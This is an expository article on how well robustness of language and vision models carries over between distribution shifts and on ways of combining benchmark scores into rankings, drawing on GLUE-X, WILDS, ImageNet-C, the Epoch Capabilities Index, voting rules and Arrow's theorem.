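Something about OLMo2 seems to help with several difficult test sets at once, though it gives no advantage on SciTail or RTE. OLMo2 7B has a lower ID score than OPT 30B but does better on WNLI, ANLI, PAWS and, narrowly, HANS. Three of these four sets contain examples designed to make shortcuts fail. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 7B was again ahead on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, but not on HANS. This comparison covers only two model families and does not show whether the cause is better language ability or earlier exposure to the test data.

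#### Limits of the experiment

For their main results, Boglioni and colleagues trained models on just 128 examples, although MNLI and SNLI each have hundreds of thousands. They wanted to compare their results with earlier work on training with few examples, but models do not always learn the task from so little data. OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on MNLI after training on MNLI. Results also varied widely between runs. OLMo2 32B trained on MNLI averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points over three runs.

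Many of the shifted scores are close to chance. On WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, all four OPT models averaged between 46.3% and 53.0%, whichever dataset they were trained on. If a model is guessing on a test set, most of the variation between its checkpoints is noise, and the correlation with any other test set will tend towards zero. Of the 21 pairs among the seven shifted test sets, 15 include at least one of these three, so the lack of a pattern for OPT may be partly due to the models' inability to do these tasks.

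Noise is a weaker explanation for OLMo2 32B, which scored well above chance on all three sets. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations, so two scores that drift slowly during training can have a high positive or negative correlation by accident. The three runs per model reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Some of the negative correlations could be real. The shortcut of relying on shared words, which misleads models on HANS, would also mislead them on PAWS, where "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words. Boglioni and colleagues do not test this explanation.

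They acknowledge that they studied only entailment and lacked the resources to test larger models. They also could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets, although their checks suggest that the models had not simply memorised them. OPT and OLMo2 are weaker than current models, and a model that scores well above chance on every test set might behave differently.

### How far the results conflict

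The studies differ in what they vary, and only some account for the ID score.

| Study | Data | What varies | ID score accounted for? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Images | Training methods, model size | Reported alongside | Gains on texture and blur, not on geography |
| Wiles and colleagues | Images | Training methods, architecture | No | Best method depends on shift and dataset |
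| Wenzel and colleagues | Images | Networks and fine-tuning settings | Yes | Other natural shifts help to predict a shifted score; corruptions do not |
| Awadalla and colleagues | Question answering | Models and ways of training them | Yes | Average over 15 datasets mostly follows the ID score |
| Jeon and colleagues | Images | Training methods, architecture | No | What helps with one shift tends to help with others |
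| Boglioni and colleagues | Entailment | Checkpoints of one model | Yes | No stable pattern |

Much of the conflict between Jeon and Boglioni arises because they ask different questions. Jeon and colleagues ask whether a method is worth using under several kinds of shift, so they retrain with it on each differently skewed training set and test the resulting models on the same balanced images. Boglioni and colleagues train a model once and give it seven different test sets, to see whether its success on one predicts its success on another. A method could be useful every time someone retrains a model with it, even if each resulting model handles some test sets well and others badly.

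Whether a gain appears to carry over also depends on whether the comparison accounts for the ID score. Suppose a training method raises the ID score and every shifted score by 5 points. The comparison by Jeon and colleagues would correctly count this as a gain that carries over to every shift. But if the baseline is that shifted scores normally rise point for point with ID scores, the residuals would not change, and it would be equally correct to say that the shifted scores rose only as much as the ID score predicts.

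Comparing checkpoints also removes most of the differences that could produce general robustness. In the simple model used earlier, a result after allowing for the ID score is g + e, where g is general robustness and e is an effect specific to one shift. If the specific effects are independent and have the same variance σ², the correlation between the results on two shifts is

ρ = Var(g) / (Var(g) + σ²).

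ρ depends on how much g varies among the models or checkpoints being compared. As an invented example, suppose e has a standard deviation of 4 points. If g also has a standard deviation of 4 points across models with different architectures and pretraining, ρ is 16/32, or 0.5. All the checkpoints of one run share the same architecture and pretraining, so the standard deviation of g among them may be only 1 point, which makes ρ 1/17, or about 0.06. General robustness could therefore differ substantially between models and still be hard to detect within one run.

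The experiment by Boglioni and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about choosing a checkpoint than about choosing a model. It gives developers good reason not to expect the checkpoint that scores best on one shifted test set to be the best on others. It is much weaker evidence about whether better pretraining makes a model more robust in general. The comparison between OPT 30B and OLMo2 7B, which were pretrained differently, suggests an advantage on some groups of test sets but not others.

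Jeon and Wiles are easier to reconcile, because they study the same three kinds of shift, many of the same methods and several of the same datasets. Jeon's finding is about whether methods help at all and Wiles's is about which method ranks first, so the remaining difference is one of emphasis. Jeon and colleagues average over datasets and see consistent gains, while Wiles and colleagues look at single datasets and find that an alteration that helps on one can hurt on another. The second finding matters more to a developer working with one dataset.

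After these allowances, the evidence suggests that robustness carries over only in part. Gains often extend to similar shifts, as from artificial to natural blur, and Wenzel and colleagues found an association between natural shifts of the same task even after adjusting for ID error. Gains extend much less reliably to different kinds of shift, such as from textures to French shops. For language, the evidence is too thin to say how far this holds, since only one of these studies examined pairs of test sets after removing the ID score, and it compared checkpoints.

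A better test for language would use many models with different pretraining, train them fully on each task, remove the influence of each task's ID score, and then correlate the residuals for test sets as different as product reviews and grammar items from school exams. Yang and colleagues' published GLUE-X scores would allow a first attempt. But with 19 models, a partial correlation would have to be at least about 0.47 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Several of the models are different sizes of the same design, so the true threshold is higher.

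## How unlike task scores are combined into one number and a ranking

If robustness carries over only partly from one shift to another, models will rank differently on different tasks, and a suite's overall ranking will depend on how it combines the scores. Most suites take a plain mean, which gives every task the same weight, but tasks on which scores vary widely still affect the ranking more than tasks on which all models score about the same. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, and each makes its own assumptions or discards some information.

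### Weights that nobody chose

ELECTRA-large leads GLUE-X with a shifted average of 74.62, 1.81 points above second-placed T5-large. The table breaks this lead down by task. Its last two columns show the spread of the 19 models' scores on each task and how much each task contributes to the variation in their averages. All calculations use the task scores that Yang and colleagues published.

| Task | ELECTRA-large | T5-large | Contribution to the lead | Range of scores | Share of variation in the averages |
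|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 37.85 | 26.30 | +1.44 | 27.6 | 20% |
| QQP | 77.24 | 72.26 | +0.62 | 12.5 | 11% |
| STS-B | 81.14 | 77.86 | +0.41 | 15.0 | 14% |
| SST-2 | 94.67 | 93.83 | +0.11 | 12.2 | 8% |
| MNLI | 76.94 | 76.36 | +0.07 | 7.9 | 8% |
| QNLI | 80.44 | 81.72 | −0.16 | 7.5 | 6% |
| MRPC | 69.96 | 72.66 | −0.34 | 14.9 | 11% |
| RTE | 78.74 | 81.52 | −0.35 | 22.8 | 22% |

ELECTRA-large leads T5-large by 1.81 points on the eight-task average. CoLA, the grammar task, accounts for 1.44 of those points, because ELECTRA-large scores 37.85 on it and T5-large scores 26.30, and the difference is divided by eight. Without CoLA, ELECTRA-large averages 79.88 and T5-large 79.46, a lead of 0.42.

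The metric is part of the reason. GLUE-X scores CoLA with the Matthews correlation and most other tasks with accuracy. If two labels are equally common and a model makes the same number of errors on each, the Matthews correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so one extra point of accuracy adds two points of correlation. Under these conditions, ELECTRA-large would have an accuracy of about 69% on the exam items and T5-large about 63%. Using these accuracies in the average would cut the overall lead to about 1.1 points. This figure is only an illustration, because the labels may not be balanced.

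The metric does not explain everything, because RTE uses accuracy and has even more influence than CoLA across the 19 models. The last column measures this influence. If m is a model's mean over k tasks and xᵢ is its score on task i, the share for that task is

Cov(xᵢ, m) / (k · Var(m)).

If all eight tasks had the same influence, each share would be 12.5%. RTE and CoLA together account for 42% of the variation, while MNLI and QNLI together account for only 13%. RTE matters almost four times as much as QNLI because the models differ more on it, not because anyone at GLUE-X decided it should.

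Leaving out CoLA also reorders models further down the ranking. BERT-large leads T5-small by 65.80 to 65.43 on the full average, but without CoLA, T5-small leads by 73.27 to 72.81, even though BERT-large scores higher on five of the seven remaining tasks. T5-small overtakes it mainly because it scores 9.57 points higher on MRPC, so removing one influential task has made another decisive.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed how much a ranking can depend on which tasks a suite includes. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so some of the reordering probably reflects very small differences in score. Still, a researcher with equally good reasons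 for choosing a different four tasks could have reported a different winner.

### Correcting for difficulty

One remedy is to divide each result by a reference model's result before averaging, as ImageNet-C does with AlexNet's errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong.

However, the choice of reference model can change the ranking. Suppose that classifier P has error rates of 50% on images with added fog and 30% on images with altered brightness, while Q has 58% and 25%. If the reference model's error rates are 80% and 40%, P's error rates average 68.75% of the reference model's and Q's average 67.5%, so Q ranks higher. If the reference model gets everything wrong, the averages are 40% for P and 41.5% for Q, so P ranks higher. Dividing by a smaller error rate makes each error count for more, so the method gives extra weight to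 conditions that the reference model handled well, even though those conditions may not be more important.

A single corruption can still dominate the average. SqueezeNet, a small classifier, makes fewer errors than AlexNet on ordinary images but has a mean corruption error of 104.4%, compared with AlexNet's 100%. JPEG compression alone accounts for half the difference.

For GLUE-X, the human annotators would be an obvious reference. Dividing every score by the human score raises CoLA's share of ELECTRA-large's lead over T5-large from 80% to 85%, because people also scored low on the exam items. Dividing each model's shortfall from 100 by the human shortfall lowers CoLA's share to 54%. Both calculations are reasonable ways of allowing for difficulty, and they move the result in opposite directions. (Three of the human scores are provisional, so the exact percentages may change.)

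Dehghani and colleagues point out that a plain mean gives extra weight to tasks with more room for improvement, and they mention the geometric mean as a possible solution. The geometric mean is the k-th root of the product of k scores, so it depends on the ratios between scores instead of the differences. On GLUE-X, it would make the problem worse. ELECTRA-large's CoLA score is 44% higher than T5-large's, while the two models differ by no more than 7% on any other task. CoLA would account for 91% of ELECTRA-large's lead in the logarithm of the geometric mean.

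### Estimating one underlying ability

A more elaborate correction is item response theory, a statistical method used in educational testing to compare students who have sat different exams. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses it to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the method as stitching benchmarks together, which is possible because many models have results on more than one of them.

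The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistical program estimates all three quantities together for every model and benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

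Epoch AI illustrates how this deals with implicit weights using WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. In a plain mean, ARC-AGI would contribute more than twice as much as WeirdML to the model's gain. In the index, both increases correspond to the same five-point gain in capability.

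*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports that before the fitting, the index rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only for comparing models.

Models do not all need results on the same benchmarks, which is a practical advantage. The main drawback is that the method assumes one ability explains most of the differences between models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low value even if it is very capable in its own field. Because the program fits everything jointly, a model's value may also shift slightly when new results for other models are added.

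The ECI measures capability, not robustness, but a researcher could fit the same kind of model to scores on shifted test sets. The model would probably give little weight to unusual shifts, because it estimates a separate slope and noise level for each benchmark, and a test set whose results do not follow the general pattern will tend to get a shallow slope or a high noise level. This makes sense for estimating a common ability, but in a suite meant to expose narrow fixes, the test set that breaks the pattern may be the most useful one.

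### Ranks and votes

Another approach is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks, without using the size of the scores. A task with widely spread scores then counts no more than one where the scores are close together.

An invented example with three models shows how the two averages can disagree. Lower ranks are better.

| Model | Reviews | Entailment | Questions | Paraphrase | Grammar | Mean | Mean rank without C | Mean rank with C |
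|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 78 | 81 | 66 | 20 | 67.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 91 | 77 | 80 | 70 | 38 | 71.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 75 | 68 | 30 | 65.6 | – | 2.6 |

When only A and B are compared, B has the higher mean because it does much better on grammar, but A has the better mean rank because it wins three of the five tasks, each by one point. Choosing between them depends on whether 18 points on grammar are worth more than one point on each of three other tasks, which neither the mean nor the mean rank can show.

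Adding C reverses the order of A and B by mean rank, even though their scores have not changed. C does worse than B on every task, but it beats A on paraphrase and grammar. This pushes A down to third place on both tasks and gives B the better mean rank.

Yang and colleagues report mean ranks for GLUE-X, called Friedman rank, alongside the mean scores. ELECTRA-large still comes first, with a mean rank of 2.13 to T5-large's 2.38. BERT-large stays ahead of T5-small with or without CoLA, because its large deficit on MRPC counts as only nine places on one task. XLNet-base is 16th by mean score but has a better mean rank than three of the models with higher mean scores. It does fairly well on MNLI and sentiment, where scores are close, and badly on RTE and CoLA, where scores vary more.

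Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, which may matter. On QNLI, BART-large scores 80.45 and ELECTRA-large 80.44, which puts BART-large one place higher. On CoLA, ELECTRA-large beats the next model by 11.55 points and also gains one place. If the QNLI difference is due to chance, luck on one task counts as much toward mean rank as a large advantage on another.

Researchers have also borrowed voting rules, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The Borda rule gives a model one point for every model ranked below it on each task, which produces the same order as mean rank. The Copeland rule compares every pair of models, counts the one that does better on a majority of tasks as the winner, and scores each model by its wins minus its losses. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, favour the Kemeny rule, which chooses the overall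 ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the task rankings, totalled across tasks.

In the example, three tasks rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The ranking A, B, C differs from each of those two tasks on two pairs, for a total of four disagreements. B, A, C has five and B, C, A has six, so A comes first under the Kemeny rule. A also wins under the Copeland rule because it beats each of the other models on three of the five tasks, but B wins under the Borda rule. Finding the Kemeny ranking takes too long when there are many models, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda rule as an approximation, which can produce a different winner, as it does here.

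They tested it on simulated scores for 20 systems and 20 tasks by reversing the true order of the systems on some tasks. The ranking from the mean became badly wrong after they had reversed two to five tasks, while their best rank-based method held up until they had reversed ten or eleven. But the reversed tasks usually had a wider spread of scores than the others, which put the mean at a disadvantage.

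The choice of rule can greatly change the ranking on a real leaderboard. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied several rules to 30 systems on the GLUE leaderboard. The Borda rule and the mean produced the same top seven, but the correlation between their complete rankings was only 0.41. The human baseline rose by as many as 13 places under some rules. Other rules produced many ties. Plurality, for example, which counts only first places, left 25 of the 30 systems tied with another.

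### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule avoids all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections in 1950, and *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies his theorem to benchmarks that combine task rankings.

Suppose that there are at least three models and two tasks, and that a rule must turn every possible set of task rankings into one overall ranking without contradictions. Arrow's theorem says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

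- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two models.
- No single task always determines the overall order.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as adding C showed. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies all three conditions but can fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from questions on formal logic, comparing models on accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever of these models a leaderboard puts first, another beats it on a majority of the measures.

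The theorem does not cover the plain mean, because the mean uses the sizes of scores as well as their order. Whether A or B has the higher mean does not depend on C's scores. But the mean assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on any other, an assumption that combining ranks does not require.

Under Arrow's theorem, no rule works for every possible set of task rankings, but a rule may still rank the models in a particular suite without contradiction. In GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large beats each of the other 18 models on most of the eight tasks. Its narrowest win is over T5-large, by five tasks to three. Comparing the next five models by majority also gives a consistent order, although XLNet-large moves up from sixth place to fourth. ELECTRA-large's first place is therefore more secure than its dependence on CoLA might suggest, but the size of its lead is not.

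### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily rankings change in practice. They define a benchmark's diversity as how much the order of models differs between its tasks, and its sensitivity as the effect of changes that should be irrelevant. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for making these measurements, gives examples of such changes, including adding weak models and altering the metric in a way that shouldn't matter. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The rankings of existing benchmarks were often highly unstable.

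Diversity has this effect because changing the weights can reorder two models only if each does better on some tasks. ELECTRA-large does better than RoBERTa-base on all eight GLUE-X tasks, so it ranks higher with any positive weights. But it does better than T5-large on only some tasks, and leaving out CoLA and counting RTE and MRPC twice would put T5-large ahead. The more the rankings differ between tasks, the more pairs of models have an order that depends on the weights.

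This is a particular problem for robustness suites. Their breadth is useful only if the shifts are unlike each other, and such shifts are more likely to rank models differently. A suite of four review sites might produce a very stable ranking, but mostly because the four test sets measure nearly the same thing. Choosing similar test sets to stabilize the ranking would defeat the purpose of a broad suite. It seems better to report which models have no definite order.

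### When a consistent ranking is possible

Gordienko and colleagues ask when majority decisions will produce a consistent ranking. They describe three conditions, each of which is enough to guarantee it:

- **Single-peaked:** it is possible to arrange the models along a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. For example, the line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones.
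- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every voter puts one of the groups entirely above or entirely below the other.
- **Distance-restricted:** no two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also require an odd number of voters, and GLUE-X has eight tasks.

They tested these conditions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, using 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The voters were metrics, whereas in most of the work above they were tasks. At least one condition held on every subject in 46.5% of the combinations. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of combinations. This share fell to 33% when the metrics included speed or length of output.

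The 99% is unsurprising, because the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. Metrics that measure almost the same thing nearly always produce similar rankings, which fits the trade-off that Zhang and Hardt found. Tasks with unlike shifts are probably more like the mixed metrics, but the experiment did not test such tasks. The conditions were also less likely to hold for larger sets of models, and most leaderboards include more models than the sets in this experiment.

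A suite can fail all three conditions and still have a consistent ranking. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of them, but majority decisions gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others though the full ranking contained a contradiction. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majority decisions directly. If no model beats all the others, a suite's designers can report a shortlist, the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group.

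### The case for the plain mean

The most practical argument for the mean is that adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's score. Rofin and colleagues tested this by starting with two randomly chosen models from the GLUE leaderboard and adding the others one at a time. The mean never changed the order of the models already included. The Borda rule changed it about eight times on average, and the Copeland rule about three times.

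Earlier leaderboards from Stanford's HELM project, which evaluates language models on many tasks, ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. This rank-based rule gives the same order as the Borda rule. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) went back to the mean score because the win rate depends on which models are compared, and because tiny changes in a task score can swap the order of two models.

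After the change, the tasks again had implicit weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first among the 22 models with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Xu and colleagues attribute its position mainly to a high score on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on two of the other four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on none.

Anyone can work out how much a single task, such as CoLA in GLUE-X, affects the mean by doing simple arithmetic on the published task scores. Finding out why a model's value in a latent-ability index has changed takes more work. The mean also preserves the size of differences, so a model that improves by 20 points on a hard shift gets more credit than one that improves by a tenth of a point. Tasks with widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking, which is sometimes appropriate. If models hardly differ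 on product reviews but differ greatly on grammar, someone who needs both should choose mainly by grammar.

This reasoning works best when every task uses the same metric. The plain mean of eight accuracies is the accuracy a user would see if all eight tasks came up equally often. A user who expects half of the work to be reviews can give reviews half the weight, and the meaning of the result is just as clear. An average that mixes accuracy with Matthews correlation can't be read this way, because a correlation is not a share of correct answers. If a suite reported accuracy on every task, alongside any other metrics, users could at least calculate an average for their own mixture of work.

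## What an average hides about one model

A plain mean gives every shift equal weight, but real use rarely includes every shift equally often, so the mean can be far too high or too low for a particular application. Suppose a developer tests two classifiers on the same four shifts. Classifier A scores 80 on each, and classifier B scores 95, 95, 95 and 35, so both have a mean of 80.

If the fourth shift makes up a share w of the texts in real use, B's expected score is

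95(1 − w) + 35w = 95 − 60w,

while A's is 80 whatever w is. B is better when w is below 0.25 and worse when it is above. Someone who meets the fourth kind of text one time in twenty should expect 92 from B, and someone who meets it half the time should expect 65. The equal-weight mean sets w at exactly 0.25, the only value at which the two models tie, so it cannot help either person choose.

### Weights from real use

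*WILDS*, the benchmark of ten real-world shifts, has a convenient notation for this. *WILDS* treats test data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, in which each domain d has a weight q(d). Accuracy is an average over examples, so a model's accuracy on the whole mixture is the weighted sum of its accuracies s(d) on the domains:

expected accuracy = Σ q(d) · s(d).

The plain mean over k domains is the special case in which every weight is 1/k. It differs from the expected accuracy by

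Σ q(d) · s(d) − mean(s) = k · Cov(q, s).

The mean is therefore misleading when a model does unusually well or badly on the kinds of text that are common in use, and uneven weights alone don't make it misleading. A's scores are all the same, so their covariance with the weights is zero and any weights give 80. If the fourth shift makes up only a tenth of use, B's expected score rises by 9 points, to 89.

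A user can often estimate the weights with little effort by counting the texts of each kind in a sample of real texts. The user has to judge where each text came from, but doesn't need the correct answers. If 20 of 100 sampled texts are of the fourth kind, a 95% interval for w runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, which is too wide to decide between A and B. With 200 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 0.18 to 0.22, and B is the better choice.

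Even someone who doesn't know the weights can use the separate scores to choose a model for each kind of text, which the two means of 80 don't allow. If a program can recognise the fourth kind, it can send those texts to A and the others to B. The expected score is then 95 − 15w, which is at least as high as either model's own score for every value of w.

### Real cases of uneven loss

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They built new test sets from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They kept SQuAD's instructions, interface and worker qualifications, and matched the lengths of its passages, so that little except the source of the text would change.

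The table gives the average loss in F1 points compared with SQuAD. The human losses are for the researchers themselves, who answered about 1,000 questions on each set after practising on 500.

| Source of the text | Questions | Loss, models | Loss, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the three | | 11.7 | 2.0 |

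The mean loss of 11.7 points does not match the loss on any of the three sources. It is about three times the loss on news and two thirds of the loss on Amazon reviews. A newspaper that relied on the mean might reject a model that would work almost as well on its articles as on Wikipedia, while a shop would underestimate the loss on its reviews.

The method of collecting questions explains little of this, because Miller and colleagues used the same method to make a new Wikipedia test set, and scores on it differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average. Chance also explains little, since the interval for a typical model on the new Wikipedia set is about ±0.6 points. Reddit posts and reviews may be slightly harder for anyone to answer questions about, but the drop in human scores suggests that this accounts for about 3 points at most.

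How unevenly performance drops across datasets also depends on the model. Models scored about 1.02 points higher on news and 1.36 points higher on Amazon reviews for each extra point on SQuAD. Better models therefore lost less on reviews than weaker ones did, but about as much on news. A single model's results can differ even more sharply. OPT 30B, for example, did well on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS.

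The satellite task in *WILDS* has a similar gap between places. A classifier trained on images from before 2013 sorts images from 2016 or later into 62 kinds of building or land use. Its accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, the region where it does worst. There are far more images of the Americas than of Africa, so a plain average over images would be closer to the American figure. For an aid agency that works only in Africa, that average would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

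This gap between regions appears only when the images are also newer than the training data, so a test on images from the same years would not have shown it. *WILDS* therefore recommends testing the combinations of shifts that occur in practice. A weighted sum of separate scores cannot replace such a test. For example, a model may do worse on Reddit posts full of typing errors than on either a clean Reddit test set or a set of Wikipedia questions with typing errors.

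### Reporting the lowest score

An alternative to the mean is the worst-group score, which is a model's lowest score on any group in a list. It is 80 for A and 35 for B. If the scores are accuracies, no weighting of the groups can give an expected accuracy below the worst-group score. A user who does not know the weights can therefore expect at least this accuracy, provided that real texts resemble the test examples in one of the groups.

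A worst-group score also suits tasks in which every group, however small, should get acceptable service, because an average can stay high while a model fails a group that makes up 2% of the data. *WILDS* uses the lowest group score for some tasks and other metrics for the rest, depending on what each application needs. The table covers eight of its ten tasks.

| Task | Score reported | Reason | ID | Shifted |
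|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | Accuracy | One new hospital, equal numbers of each label | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | F1 for each species, then averaged | Rare species matter most | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in field images | Mean over photo sessions | Sessions differ in size and difficulty | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Toxic comments | Lowest of 16 groups | Fair treatment of comments about each identity | 92.2 | 56.0 |
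| Land use in satellite images | Lowest of five regions | Similar accuracy in every region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth in satellite images | Lower of urban and rural correlations | Differences within each are hard to predict | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Stars in Amazon reviews | 10th percentile of users | Consistent quality for different users | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Next token in computer code | Accuracy on class and method names | Earlier tools did badly on them | 75.4 | 67.9 |

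For comments and reviews, the ID column gives the average over all test examples, because many groups are too small for a separate ID test.

On the wildlife task, the same models that lost 16 points on the species average lost only 4 in plain accuracy, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, and a model can score well on those while missing rare species, so an ecologist who wants to count endangered animals needs the species average.

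The 10th percentile used for Amazon reviews is a compromise between the average and the worst case. Nine in ten users get at least that accuracy, but the score does not depend on the one user for whom the model does worst, who may have written only a few strange reviews.

### What can go wrong with a minimum

The lowest score is noisier than the mean because it often comes from a small group. In the comment task, average accuracy was 92.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across training runs, while worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On the validation data, the same type of model had almost the same average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 50.5%.

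The lowest observed group score also tends to be too low, since a group can come last by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 100 test examples. The lowest observed score will be about 76% on average with four groups and 73% with 16, so the same model looks worse when the test data is divided into more groups of this size.

The choice of groups also affects which kinds of error are visible. *WILDS* divides comments by which of eight identities they mention and then by whether they are toxic. Models trained to balance toxic and non-toxic comments classified 92.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians correctly, but only 69.2% of toxic ones. For comments that mention Black people, the figures were 72.2% and 79.6%. The models therefore missed many toxic comments that mention Christians and wrongly flagged many non-toxic comments that mention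 Black people.

The lowest of these 16 scores is 69.2%, for toxic comments about Christians. If the groups ignored toxicity, all comments about Christians would form one group, and its accuracy would be above 80% as long as most of them are harmless. Comments about Black people would then score lower than comments about Christians. The choice of groups therefore determines which failure looks worst, and a failure outside the chosen identities does not appear at all.

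A low score may also come from hard examples instead of a shift, as it seems to on ANLI. The wheat task has 21 photo sessions, and a model trained on fields elsewhere scored lowest on one in the United States, with 16.0%. But a model trained on half the images from each test session still scored only 34.7% there, partly because leaves hid some of the wheat. In another American session, the scores were 48.9% without such training and 73.3% with it. The shift therefore lowered the score more in the second session (by 24.4 points, against 18.7 in the first), although that session's score was far from the lowest. *WILDS* gives this difference in difficulty as its reason for using the mean for wheat.

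The mean hides as much variation here. The average gain from training on the test sessions was 13.7 points, but gains for individual sessions ranged from 1.2 to 31.0.

Finally, the minimum depends only on the lowest score. Ranked this way, a model that scored 36 on all four shifts in the opening example would beat B, which scores 35 on one and 95 on the rest, though few people would prefer it. Improving the lowest score can also lower the average. One training method, which gives extra weight to whichever group the model handles worst, raised worst-group accuracy on comments from 56.0% to 70.0% but cut average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.9%. That is probably a good trade for a comment moderator, but the worst-group score alone would not show the drop in average accuracy.

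### HARMONY

Another approach is to keep the mean and add a measure of how evenly a model performs. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes one called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1. The paper covers 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families.

The calculation starts by dividing a benchmark into k subdomains, such as the branches of biology in a biology test. Subdomain i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ. The remaining steps are:

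1. Calculate the model's overall accuracy, μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ.
2. Give each subdomain a closeness score, Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), which is 1 if its accuracy equals μ and falls towards 0 as the two move apart.
3. Turn these into shares that add up to 1, pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ.
4. Calculate HARMONY = −(1/log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The last line divides the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, by its largest possible value. The width b is 1.4826 times the median distance of the accuracies from their median, or 0.02, whichever is larger. HARMONY also falls if the subdomains differ greatly in size. For example, two subdomains with equal accuracy that hold 90% and 10% of the questions have a HARMONY of only 0.47.

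Uzunoğlu and colleagues defined subdomains separately for each model by grouping questions for which it predicts similar text. When they instead used fixed groups based on the questions' wording, the results correlated with the originals at about 0.90, so the findings don't depend much on how the questions are grouped.

They then removed questions that closely resembled others, cutting more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. This usually raised HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research, and the PubMedQA change was statistically significant for many models. The general pattern held when they removed the same share of questions from every benchmark.

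Removing near-duplicates changes how much each subdomain counts, so the experiment confirms on real benchmarks that an average can depend heavily on its weights. The new average is not necessarily better. If a hospital's questions are mostly of one type, a benchmark dominated by that type may be a good predictor of how well a model will do there. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the removal as a diagnosis, not as advice on building benchmarks.

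An example with four test sets of equal size shows a weakness in HARMONY. The scores below are invented, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

| Scores | Mean | Lowest | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 65, 65, 95, 95 | 80 | 65 | 1.00 |
| 95, 95, 95, 35 | 80 | 35 | 0.79 |
| 95, 95, 95, 85 | 92.5 | 85 | 0.79 |

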